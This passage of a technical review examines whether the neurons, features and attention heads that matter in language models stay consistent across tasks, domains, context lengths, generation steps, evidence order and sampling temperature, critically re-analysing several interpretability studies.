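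This table also shows a problem with one of the paper's controls. To show that a circuit matters, the researchers compared ablating it with ablating a random set of components from outside the circuit, which they describe as matched in size and component type. A Gemma circuit with 22 of the 26 MLP blocks leaves only four for the control, so a full match is impossible.

### Sparse autoencoder features

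In Gemma-2-2B, features behave mostly like neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while components reached at least 91% on every task. The specificity gaps of features and neurons were almost equal, at 28.3% and 29.7% of baseline accuracy. Feature reuse did not rise on the three tasks tested with a dictionary four times as large.

Most of the difference in reuse comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature circuits also had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits with similar effects.

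The IOI results show that recurring units can be irrelevant to the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, 256 features appear in at least half of the IOI circuits, yet removing all of them leaves accuracy at 100%. Removing the top 10% of features for each prompt lowers the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by more than 100,000. The paper concludes that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between prompts. This is plausible, although the second ablation removes 1,000 to 3,000 features, several times as many as the first.

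### Mathematics, code and general text

A domain is broader than a task, so its prompts may need many different computations. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the neurons selected for three domains: mathematics problems (MATH-500), Python programming tasks (MBPP+) and general text (WikiText-2).

Their score uses neither a corrupted prompt nor a gradient. Each MLP neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, its activation $a_j$ times a fixed weight vector $w_j$. These vectors sum to the MLP's output, $\Delta r$. At each token position, the score measures how much the neuron contributes in the direction of that output:

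$$e_j = a_j\, w_j^\top \frac{\Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r \rVert}.$$

The scores of all neurons in the MLP add up to the length of its output. RACE ranks the neurons within each layer by a lower bound on their average score, which penalises erratic contributions. It treats attention the same way. An "attention neuron" is a single entry in the combined output of a layer's heads, so it is much smaller than a head.

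The table gives the Jaccard index for all three domains together, averaged over layers. The last column is the value for three random selections.

| Share of neurons selected | Attention | MLP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 | 0.004 |

Wang and colleagues take the index of 0.264 to mean that about 26% of the selected attention neurons are shared by all domains. But the shared part of each list is larger than the index suggests. If the lists are the same size, it is about 35% to 52%, depending on how much pairs of lists also overlap. For MLP neurons, the range is 12% to 22%.

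Attention neurons are clearly more alike across these domains than MLP neurons, but there is no baseline comparing two samples from the same domain. If MLP rankings are noisier, part of the gap would appear even without a change of domain. RACE also scores mathematics and code on tokens the model generates, but WikiText-2 on text supplied to it, so some of the difference between domains may come from whether the model is generating text or reading it.

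Wang and colleagues tested the lists on Qwen3-4B. They removed neurons that also ranked high on WikiText-2, then set the top 1% of the remaining MLP neurons in each layer to zero. The table shows the increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text:

| Source of the neurons | Code | Mathematics | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77% | 24% | 3% |
| Mathematics | 25% | 129% | 3% |

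The effect on WikiText-2 is small partly because the filter removed the neurons that matter most there, as measured by the same score. The filter doesn't explain the difference between code and mathematics, so that difference is good evidence for some specialisation of MLP neurons. Attention neurons showed much less specialisation. Using the attention list for code raised perplexity by 6.2% on both code and mathematics.

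### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Human brains use largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical events and reasoning about other people. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) test whether neurons in language models are divided along the same lines. They use 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

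Han and colleagues scored MLP neurons with attribution patching and kept the top 0.1% for each task. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "Ali just won the competition" should lead to "joyful" and "Ali just lost the competition" to "sad".

The lists of selected neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. If these are plain Jaccard indices, two lists share about 23% of their neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. Random lists would have an index of 0.05%. The selected reasoning neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but only to 0.15% even if they all lay in one-third of the layers. Different domains use mostly different neurons, but they share far more than chance predicts.

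The clustering test groups the tasks without using the four predefined domains, by repeatedly merging those with similar overlaps, and then compares the resulting clusters with the domains. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between the two groupings, and is 1 for identical groupings and 0 on average for random ones. It was 0.78, so the clusters largely matched the domains.

Han and colleagues also replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values from the alternative prompts, and measured the loss of accuracy on every other task:

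| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Overall, the average loss is 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them. The within-domain average mainly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so 380 of the 580 ordered within-domain pairs. Nine of its tasks are arithmetic, and some of these present the same type of problem in digits and in words. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the within-domain average to 19.1%. The difference between within-domain and cross-domain losses remains large, but it is much larger for language than for social reasoning.

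These results are compatible with the low neuron overlap in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, because its six tasks mostly come from different domains or require different operations. A study with several tasks per domain can detect neurons that related tasks share. The separation between neurons for different kinds of reasoning would be hard to see at the level of whole MLP blocks, because these neurons lie in the same layers.

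### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts and gives each one a weight. Tokens from different domains could therefore use different neurons simply because the router sends them to different experts.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six such models. Their text covers chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All except code appear both as text-generation and as multiple-choice data, which gives nine groups of 128 documents. They split each group into two halves and scored neuron $i$ in expert $e$ by

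$$I_i^e = \left(\sum_t \left[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\right]^2\right)^{1/2} \lVert w_i^e \rVert,$$

where $p^e(t)$ is the router's weight for the expert at token $t$, $a_i^e(t)$ the neuron's activation and $w_i^e$ its output vector. The score measures the size of the neuron's contribution, and it is zero if the router never selects the expert. It does not test whether the contribution affects the answer, although a separate ablation confirmed that the models rely on the selected neurons.

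The table gives the share of one list that appears in the other, as a range over the six models:

| Neurons selected in each layer | Within domains | Across domains | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.79–68.07% | 8.47–12.64% | 1% |
| 6.25% | 57.77–74.33% | 15.23–23.68% | 6.25% |

Converted to the Jaccard scale, the 1% row is 0.34–0.52 within domains and 0.04–0.07 across them. The within-domain values serve as a split-half ceiling. Based on the midpoints of the ranges, the overlap across domains is only about 16% of the way from chance to the ceiling at 1% selection and 22% at 6.25%. Changing the domain therefore changes the lists far more than taking a new sample of documents from the same domain.

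Although overlap between pairs of groups is low, 60% to 72% of the neurons on a group's list at 6.25% selection also appear on the list of at least one of the other eight groups. Those eight include the same subject in the other format, so a shared neuron may still be important in only one domain.

To separate the choice of neurons from the choice of experts, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed its actual number of neurons but the neurons within it were random:

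$$O_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e \frac{c_e\, c'_e}{N}.$$

Here $c_e$ and $c'_e$ are the numbers of neurons from expert $e$ in the two halves' lists, $N$ is the number of neurons per expert, and $k$ is the length of each list. At 6.25% selection, the observed overlap within domains was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than this. The overlap within a domain therefore reflects shared neurons within experts as well as shared experts. Same-domain pairs also kept their advantage when Zhou and colleagues divided each score by how often the router used the expert.

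A single expert can also contain neurons for several domains, although the router tends to select it for the domains that are overrepresented among its neurons.

### Attention heads

A model has many more heads than MLP blocks, so two tasks are less likely to share heads by chance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's finding that the circuits for IOI and for a question about coloured objects share 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. They interpreted the overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm. This is plausible for related tasks, but two tasks could also share a head because every task needs it.

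In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Random circuits with the same numbers of blocks and heads would share about four blocks and no heads. One of the three heads sends 76% of its attention from the end of the prompt to the beginning-of-text marker, so it probably doesn't gather information about the task. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, and attends strongly to the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. The third splits its attention between the marker and the body, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

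The second pattern shows how a head can be important for several tasks without containing an algorithm for any of them. It may simply collect whatever tokens the current task depends on. However, the evidence comes from attention weights on 16 prompts per task, which do not show what information the head carries.

Researchers studying how models learn from examples in the prompt distinguish several kinds of heads by function. Yang, Cho and Inoue separate task recognition, which means identifying the possible answers (such as "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task), from task learning, which means matching inputs to the right answers.

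Researchers can identify task-recognition and task-learning heads from the directions in the residual stream that correspond to the task's labels. A task-recognition head moves the residual stream towards the space spanned by these directions, which makes the labels more likely as a group. A task-learning head moves it within that space towards the correct label. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers can find them from attention patterns on repeated text, without specifying any labels.

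These definitions affect which heads we should expect to generalise across datasets. A dataset with different labels changes the directions used to score task-recognition and task-learning heads, so a head can leave either list even if its behaviour hasn't changed. Induction heads don't depend on labels in this way and should carry over most easily. Task-recognition heads should be more likely to recur when datasets share labels, while task-learning heads also depend on how inputs map to those labels. These expectations come from the definitions, and differences in overlap between the three kinds would partly reflect how researchers find them.

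### Vocabulary, answer format and accuracy

Tasks within a domain often share words, which could make their maps similar even without shared reasoning. For example, social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues addressed this with GPT-2, which represents what these words mean but performs at chance on the reasoning tasks. Its maps separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

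This comparison is only moderately convincing. GPT-2 is much smaller than the other models, and attribution scores may be mostly noise when a model can't do the task. Noisy maps would also fail to show the domains. In a more direct control, Han and colleagues found that neuron overlap carried information beyond the semantic similarity of the prompts. In the mixture-of-experts models, Zhou and colleagues compared only tokens that occur in every domain, and most of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. Vocabulary therefore seems to explain part of the sharing, but not most of the separation between domains.

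Answer format is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Zhou and colleagues compared generation and multiple-choice data on the same subject, the lists of important neurons overlapped by an average of 35.1%. The overlap between two samples with the same subject and format was 60.9% for generation and 67.3% for multiple choice. Changing only the format therefore replaces a large part of the list, which is consistent with the earlier results on judging tasks.

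The multiple-choice tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* show the opposite effect, where a shared format creates overlap. Neuron circuits overlap most between the two ARC sets. Both sets cover science, but the corrupted prompts keep the question and only reorder the options. A neuron that recalls the relevant fact equally well on the original and corrupted prompts therefore gets little or no score, while a neuron that links the answer to its label can score highly.

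CopyColors uses the same kind of corruption but requires no scientific knowledge. In Gemma-2-2B, at least 170 or so of the 460 neurons in the ARC Easy circuit also belong to the CopyColors circuit, which has 6,874 neurons. Only 13 would be expected by chance. This lower bound comes from the paper's average overlaps, which imply that ARC Easy shares about 560 neurons with the other five tasks in total, counting a neuron once for each task. All pairs of tasks that leave out CopyColors share only about 383, so ARC Easy can share at most that many with the other four tasks and must share the rest with CopyColors.

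The Jaccard index does not show this because, given the difference in size, it cannot exceed 460/6,874, or 0.07. Some of the apparent specificity of neuron circuits therefore comes from their difference in size. The overlap may come more from choosing an option than from a common subject.

Results on two programming benchmarks suggest a similar problem with domain labels. Wang and colleagues used MBPP+ to select five MLP neurons per layer in Qwen3-4B, without filtering out generally active ones, and set them to zero. Accuracy on MBPP+ fell only from 82.3% to 74.3%, while accuracy on another Python benchmark, HumanEval+, fell from 83.5% to zero. Losing a general ability to program should have greatly reduced accuracy on both, so the neurons probably also affect something particular to how HumanEval+ presents problems or expects answers.

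When a model mostly gets a task wrong, its importance scores may have little to do with solving that task, so differences in accuracy can distort a map. Han and colleagues limited this problem by using only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. Average accuracy was also similar across domains, from 81% to 85%. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the Gemma models answer IOI perfectly but score only 57% to 64% on Boolean logic, where guessing gives about 50%. The Boolean component circuits are still consistent across prompts, even though ablating them changes accuracy little more than the random control does, so a stable map is not evidence that the model can do the task.

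Some units rank highly because the model depends on them for nearly every input. In extreme cases, removing such neurons breaks the model on all inputs. When Wang and colleagues removed the five unfiltered MLP neurons per layer selected for code, perplexity rose by 264% on code but by 741% on WikiText-2. Scores based on contribution size are especially likely to select these general neurons because they don't compare the original prompt with a corrupted one. Even scores that make this comparison can include general-purpose units that carry the difference between the prompts to the output.

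A split-half ceiling within one domain controls for sampling noise and instability in the selection rule, but it does not show which property of the data makes the halves alike. Two halves of a medical dataset share question style, answer format and typical length as well as subject. Separating the effects of these properties would require at least two independent datasets per domain, each in the same set of formats, with similar model accuracy and vocabulary that overlaps across domains.

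## Do the important units change with context length and from token to token?

When a model copies an answer from a long text, the attention heads that do the copying change from token to token, but most come from a pool of about 100. The arrangement of the evidence in the prompt can also change which heads matter. The effect of context length is less clear, because few studies seem to have compared the important heads at different lengths.

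### Retrieval heads

Most of the evidence concerns retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them with the needle-in-a-haystack test. This test hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model generates that same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies,

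$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes these heads from induction heads, because a retrieval head finds a passage that a question asks for, often from far away, instead of continuing a repeated pattern.

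Wu and colleagues used three combinations of question, needle and background text. They ran each at 20 context lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths from the start to the end of the text. This gave about 600 tests per model. They averaged each head's score over these tests and counted a head as a retrieval head if the average was at least 0.1. Later work, such as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), still applies a fixed threshold to this score.

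"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" (2024) claimed that every long-context model it studied, from four model families, had a small set of retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy relevant text from the context. About 3% to 6% of heads scored high enough to count. Models derived from the same base model seemed to reuse the same heads, since their scores correlated above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between families. Some heads were active in every test (12 in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and 36 in Yi-6B-200K), while weaker ones copied only certain parts of the needle, the text hidden in the context for the model to find. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score on this task below 50%, while masking random heads lowered it much less.

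*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) counted retrieval heads in small models before and after continued pretraining. In one configuration with 96 heads, the average number of retrieval heads rose from four to seven. All of the earlier heads remained, but they made up only a little over half of the new set, which qualifies the claim about reuse. Continued pretraining changes the weights, so this result doesn't show whether the heads change with the input.

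The score also counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that find a relevant passage the model then paraphrases or reasons about.

### From one token to the next

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* applies the copying test at each generation step instead of averaging over the whole answer. A head is active at a step if its highest attention weight falls on the needle token that the model generates. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random string of letters and digits, which the model couldn't have memorised. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random sampling didn't affect the results.

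The researchers compared the active heads at each step with a fixed list, the $k$ heads with the highest average scores. The last column below is calculated from the others:

| Model | Heads active per step | Active at least once | Jaccard, k = 20 | Jaccard, k = 50 | Jaccard, k = 100 | Share of active heads in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 96% |
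| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 | over 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 99% |

Most of the fall in the Jaccard index is due to set size, though the paper concludes from it that the active heads come from a long tail and don't just rotate within a slightly larger pool. If 13 heads are active and the fixed list has 100, the index can't exceed 0.13. The observed value for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.12, so nearly all of its active heads are on the 100-head list. The top 20 heads include roughly two-thirds of the active heads in each model.

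The paper's entropy calculation doesn't support the conclusion. It compares the entropy of the heads' activity, 3.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, with a baseline of 3.0 for 20 equally active heads. But the baseline gives each head a probability of 1/20, as if only one were active at a time. If a random 13 of the same 20 heads were active at each step, the paper's formula would give 5.6, so an entropy of 3.8 is not evidence that more than 20 heads take part.

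### How both descriptions can be true

A head's average score in this test is the share of steps at which it is active. A fixed list therefore ranks heads by how often they copy, while the active set shows which ones copy now. The overlaps for Llama-3.1-8B imply approximately these rates:

| Rank in the fixed list | Share of steps at which an average head is active |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | 43% |
| 21–50 | 8% |
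| 51–100 | 3% |
| 101–1,024 | 0.06% |

A head in the top 20 is several hundred times as likely to be active as one outside the top 100, but a typical top-20 head is still inactive at more than half of the steps. At least 138 heads outside the top 100 are active at some step, but together they contribute only about 4% of all activity.

The heads that Wu and colleagues described as always active may also copy only some tokens of the needle, because the study counted a head as active in a test if it copied at least one. A head that copies one token out of ten in every test is always active by this definition, even though it never copies the other nine.

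In Llama-3.1-8B, the active sets at consecutive steps have a Jaccard index of 0.28, so they share five or six of their 13 heads. In the other models the index is between 0.32 and 0.51. Some of this turnover may come from the all-or-nothing score. For example, a head would go from active to inactive if its weight on the correct token fell from 0.40 to 0.39 while its weight on another token rose from 0.39 to 0.40, although its attention had hardly changed. The paper doesn't report a comparison of the same answer token across different background texts, which would help show how much of the turnover depends on the token being copied.

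### Can the fixed heads replace the active ones?

The researchers tested whether the active heads are necessary by running the model normally at each step, identifying the active heads, then masking them and generating the token again. For comparison, they masked the same number of heads chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the active heads reduced accuracy to almost zero at nearly every context length and needle depth, while masking heads from the fixed list caused failures at only some.

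This shows that the model needs the heads that are copying at that moment, but it is weaker evidence that the fixed heads can't do the same job. With about 13 heads masked, the fixed-list condition leaves at least a third of the active heads working at a typical step, whereas the other condition removes them all. The 2024 study's results suggest that masking a longer fixed list can also disable retrieval. In addition, one wrong character made the whole answer count as wrong. A model that gets each token of a 20-token answer right 95% of the time gets the whole answer right only 36% of the time.

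A second experiment masked up to 20 active heads and counted the heads that became active in response. When at least five heads were masked, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the newly active heads were on the top-20 list, taking each run at the step where this count was highest. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20.

The fixed heads took over some of the copying, but not enough. However, masking the active heads had also masked many of the fixed ones, since eight or nine of the top 20 are active at a typical step. The paper calls the active heads irreplaceable, but the result doesn't show whether they have a special role or whether too few working retrieval heads were left.

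The researchers repeated the first experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They scored each head by the share of its attention on the supporting facts, ignoring attention to the first tokens of the prompt and the most recent tokens. Masking the highest-scoring heads at each step again hurt performance more than masking fixed or random heads, so the result doesn't depend entirely on literal copying.

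### Predicting and using the active heads

The model's final hidden state partly predicts which heads are active. The researchers looked for the combination of hidden-state entries and the combination of head scores that correlated most strongly with each other. The correlation was 0.97 at the same step, 0.93 one step later and 0.915 two steps later. A small neural network trained on the hidden state also identified the active heads at the same step, with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86. F1 combines the share of active heads that the network found with the share of heads it labeled active that really were.

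The paper interprets these results as a sign of internal planning. The same-step results can't show planning, because the final hidden state comes from the last layer, after all the heads have acted. The correlations with later steps are more relevant, but the random strings had a standard format with hyphens at fixed places, so the model's position in the string could explain part of these correlations. The correlations also describe only the best-predicted pattern of activity, which needn't cover every head.

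A practical test asked whether choosing heads anew at each step helps a model find evidence. The system hid the context while the model drafted an answer to a HotpotQA question. When the draft looked unreliable, it revealed the passages that five heads attended to most, and the model rewrote the answer. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Model | Five heads predicted at each step | Five fixed heads | Five random heads at each step |
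|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6 | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4 | 42.8 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 27.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.2 | 18.6 | 8.2 |

The predicted heads did clearly better in Llama-3.1-8B but clearly worse in Llama-3.2-3B. The differences in the other models are under two percentage points and probably within sampling error. All the scores are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 questions, in which case a single score would have a standard error of about two points.

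The advantage in Llama-3.1-8B also nearly disappears with more heads: with ten, the predicted set scored 28.6%, and the fixed and random sets both scored 28.0%. The fixed list is therefore a reasonable choice for this use, even though it doesn't show which heads are active at a given token.

### Context length

Few studies appear to directly compare head sets at different context lengths. Wu and colleagues had about 30 tests at each of their 20 lengths, enough for at least a rough estimate of which heads matter at each length, but they published only averages across lengths, which don't show whether the important heads change with length.

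*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, tracking one fixed set of heads as the context grew. The researchers had selected these heads by how much they attended to relevant text in a different question-answering dataset. In the new task, the prompt lists connections between points, and the model must follow a path from one point to another. Each point on the correct path has only one outgoing connection, so the model just has to look up the next connection repeatedly.

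As the context grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's single-step accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the correct connection was still among the 5% that received the most attention from the fixed heads. But the attention it received fell sharply, roughly in line with accuracy.

Attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight on the right token can fall without any change in its rank. Suppose a head gives the right token a score 7 higher than every other token before normalisation. Its attention weight is then

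$$\frac{e^7}{e^7 + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of other tokens. With 1,000 other tokens the weight is 0.52, and with 32,000 it is 0.03. The head passes the copying test at both lengths because the right token still has the highest weight. However, far less of that token's information reaches the head's output, so its causal effect could be much smaller. A map based on the top-ranked token could therefore stay the same while a map based on patching changed.

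The result is a limited test of invariance. A longer list has more connections in its top 5%, so the correct one could fall from 5th to 40th place and still be included. Tracking a fixed set of heads also can't show whether other heads become important in longer contexts.

Ye and colleagues showed that the fixed heads' ranking remains useful. At each step, they used these heads to select relevant tokens, then increased all heads' attention to those tokens. This gave relative improvements of up to 25% on two benchmarks with 128,000-token contexts.

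In the path task, length and difficulty increase together, because every added connection is another plausible wrong choice. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring predictions of the same final 128 tokens at every length. To keep its performance in longer contexts, the model needed to attend to more tokens, although they were a smaller share of the context. Some of the added text was useful for prediction, so length wasn't the only change. The study also counted attended tokens, not important heads.

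Length can't be completely separated from position either. A longer prompt must put the evidence farther from the start, farther from the end, or both. Researchers could keep the question and evidence fixed and add irrelevant text only at the start of the prompt, then repeat the test with the text added between the evidence and the question instead. If the maps changed in only one version, that would suggest which distance matters.

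Comparisons across context lengths also need to match accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input. If a model fails more often at long contexts, its retrieval heads will therefore look less active there, even if its successful answers use the same heads at every length.

### The order of the evidence

Reordering a prompt without changing its length can still change which units are important. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested this by varying the inputs to Pythia-410M while keeping its weights fixed. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or 150 Bs and 50 Cs, followed by 50 As and a short cue. They measured the logit difference between two possible next words, "various" and "successful". Neither was correct, but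 the number of Bs affected which one had the higher logit.

For each order of the symbols, Li and colleagues looked for a small set of heads behind this count effect. They added up to 12 heads one at a time, choosing those that did most to remove the effect under ablation and to reproduce it under patching. The sets had one head when the Bs came first, 12 when the Cs came first, three when the symbols alternated, and six to eight in the three listed sets for random orders. These are the Jaccard indices calculated from the listed heads:

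| | Cs first | Alternating | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0 | 0.33 | 0.13–0.17 |
| Cs first | – | 0.15 | 0.20–0.27 |
| Alternating | – | – | 0.38–0.50 |
| Random order | – | – | 0.56–0.86 |

Much of the disagreement between the sets comes from their sizes. The Bs-first set contains only head 2 in layer 10. This head is also in the alternating set, and all three alternating heads are in every listed random-order set, so the overlaps among these orders are as high as the set sizes allow. The Cs-first set, however, doesn't contain head 2 in layer 10, which was sufficient on its own when the Bs came first.

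The location of the change in the prompt can't explain this, because in both block orders, increasing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 replaces Cs with Bs at the same positions, 51 to 150. The orders differ in the surrounding text, including whether Bs or Cs come right before the As.

For the three non-random orders, all five random seeds used the same prompts, so the fact that they selected identical heads isn't evidence of stability, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts differed between seeds only for the random orders, where the selected sets overlapped by 0.56 to 0.86. Against that rough ceiling, the overlap of 0.20 to 0.27 with the set for the Cs-first order suggests that order has a real effect.

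The count effect was also much smaller when the Bs came first (0.24) than when the Cs did (1.97), so one head had a much smaller effect to remove. When the Cs came first, even 12 heads removed only 66% of the effect.

Heads sometimes transferred between prompts even when the lists differed. Li and colleagues scored patching on a scale where 1 means it exactly reproduced the count effect, 0 means no improvement, and negative values mean it made the match worse. The 12 heads found with the Cs first scored 0.96 on prompts with the Bs first, although none of them were among the heads found with the Bs first. These heads are all in later layers and may receive information from the head in layer 10, which could explain the transfer.

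The alternating set scored −0.47 on the same prompts, even though it contains that head, so its two additional heads must have pushed the output much too far or in the wrong direction. When the set for every order had eight heads, scores between different orders still ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so unequal set sizes don't explain all of the variation.

The same study includes a small test of context length. When the number of As after the evidence rose from 0 to 100, the average number of selected heads grew from 5.25 to 6.5 and the average count effect fell from 1.95 to 1.52. Li and colleagues selected the heads again at each length but did not compare which heads they selected, so the results don't show whether the original heads remained important.

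### Heads selected for stability

By contrast, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Heads*, found heads that attend to the relevant documents wherever these appear in the prompt. They took 5,000 HotpotQA questions, each with two relevant documents and eight distractors, and inserted the relevant ones at nine different positions. They counted a head as activated if it attended more to both relevant documents than to any distractor. At each of the nine positions, an expert head had to be activated on more than 60% of questions and rank in the top 10% for attention to the relevant documents.

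Stability is therefore part of the definition, so the finding is that such heads exist. There are 18 in Llama-3-8B, 12 in Mistral-7B and 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B, counting both those that qualify when the model reads the question and those that qualify when it writes the answer. The wider set of activated heads did change with the position of the relevant documents. More heads were activated when the documents were at the beginning or end, and fewer, with stronger attention, when they were in the middle.

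A better measure of invariance would divide the number of expert heads by the number that meet the two thresholds in at least one position. This ratio is the Jaccard index for all nine positions together. The paper plots both groups but doesn't report the ratio. Accuracy also fell when the evidence was in the middle, so some of the change in activated heads may be due to the task being harder there.

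Even heads chosen for stability across positions can depend on the stage of generation. For a document-ranking test, the researchers selected five expert heads by attention from the question and five by attention from the answer. The two lists shared two heads each in Llama and Qwen and four in Mistral (Jaccard indices of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.67).

As with function-vector and concept-vector heads, different selection criteria can explain the contrast with Li and colleagues' results. Expert heads are consistent in where they attend. The researchers used them successfully to rank documents but didn't test whether the model's answers depend on them.

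## Does sampling temperature change which units matter?

Sampling temperature can't change what any unit does on a given text, because it acts on the model's output after every head and MLP has run. It can still change which units appear important, either by changing the output measure used to score them or by changing the text the model generates. No published study seems to report how much the important units overlap across temperatures, so this answer is based mostly on how generation works.

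### Where temperature enters

The decoder, the program that picks the next token, divides every logit by the temperature $T$ and converts the results into probabilities:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The sampler draws a token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With the same logits, the most likely token has a probability of 0.87 at $T = 0.5$, 0.64 at $T = 1$ and 0.45 at $T = 2$. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually takes the token with the highest logit instead, which is called greedy decoding.

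For a fixed text, every activation is therefore the same at every temperature. Hydari and Iqbal point out that runs can still differ slightly because of numerical precision or the other requests in the same server batch. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found some variation between runs even with greedy decoding and attributed it to floating-point effects. Because these differences occur even without sampling, a comparison of temperatures has to account for them separately.

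The argument also relies on the weights being fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that sampling at a high temperature during training held back changes in internal activity that a lower temperature produced. This result compares two models trained at different temperatures, rather than one trained model sampled at different temperatures.

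Many maps involve no generated text. The IOI maps, for example, are based on scores for the first token after a prompt that researchers wrote. Temperature can affect such a map only if the output measure includes temperature.

### Output measures with and without temperature

Dividing all logits by $T$ also divides the logit difference by $T$, so each unit's effect on it changes by the same factor:

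$$S_T = \frac{S}{T}.$$

The ranking of the units stays the same, and so does any top-k set. Rankings based on averages over prompts or on gradient estimates don't change either, because these quantities scale in the same way. Faithfulness based on the logit difference also stays the same, because $T$ cancels in $(m - b')/(b - b')$. However, a fixed threshold can select different units at different temperatures. With a threshold of 0.5, a head whose effect is 0.8 at $T = 1$ drops out of the map at $T = 2$, where its effect is 0.4.

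Measures based on probabilities can reorder the units. Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 4, a rival has 3 and twenty other tokens have 0. Ablating head A raises the rival's logit to 4, and ablating head B raises the logits of the twenty others to 1:

| Effect of the ablation | Head | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the scaled logit difference between the correct token and the rival | A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
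| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the correct token's probability | A | 0.377 | 0.154 | 0.019 |
| | B | 0.032 | 0.154 | 0.067 |
| KL divergence between the outputs before and after | A | 0.327 | 0.099 | 0.017 |
| | B | 0.025 | 0.098 | 0.028 |

Measured by probability, head A is about twelve times as important as head B at $T = 0.5$. They are equally important at $T = 1$, and head B is more than three times as important as head A at $T = 2$. The order also reverses when importance is measured by KL divergence.

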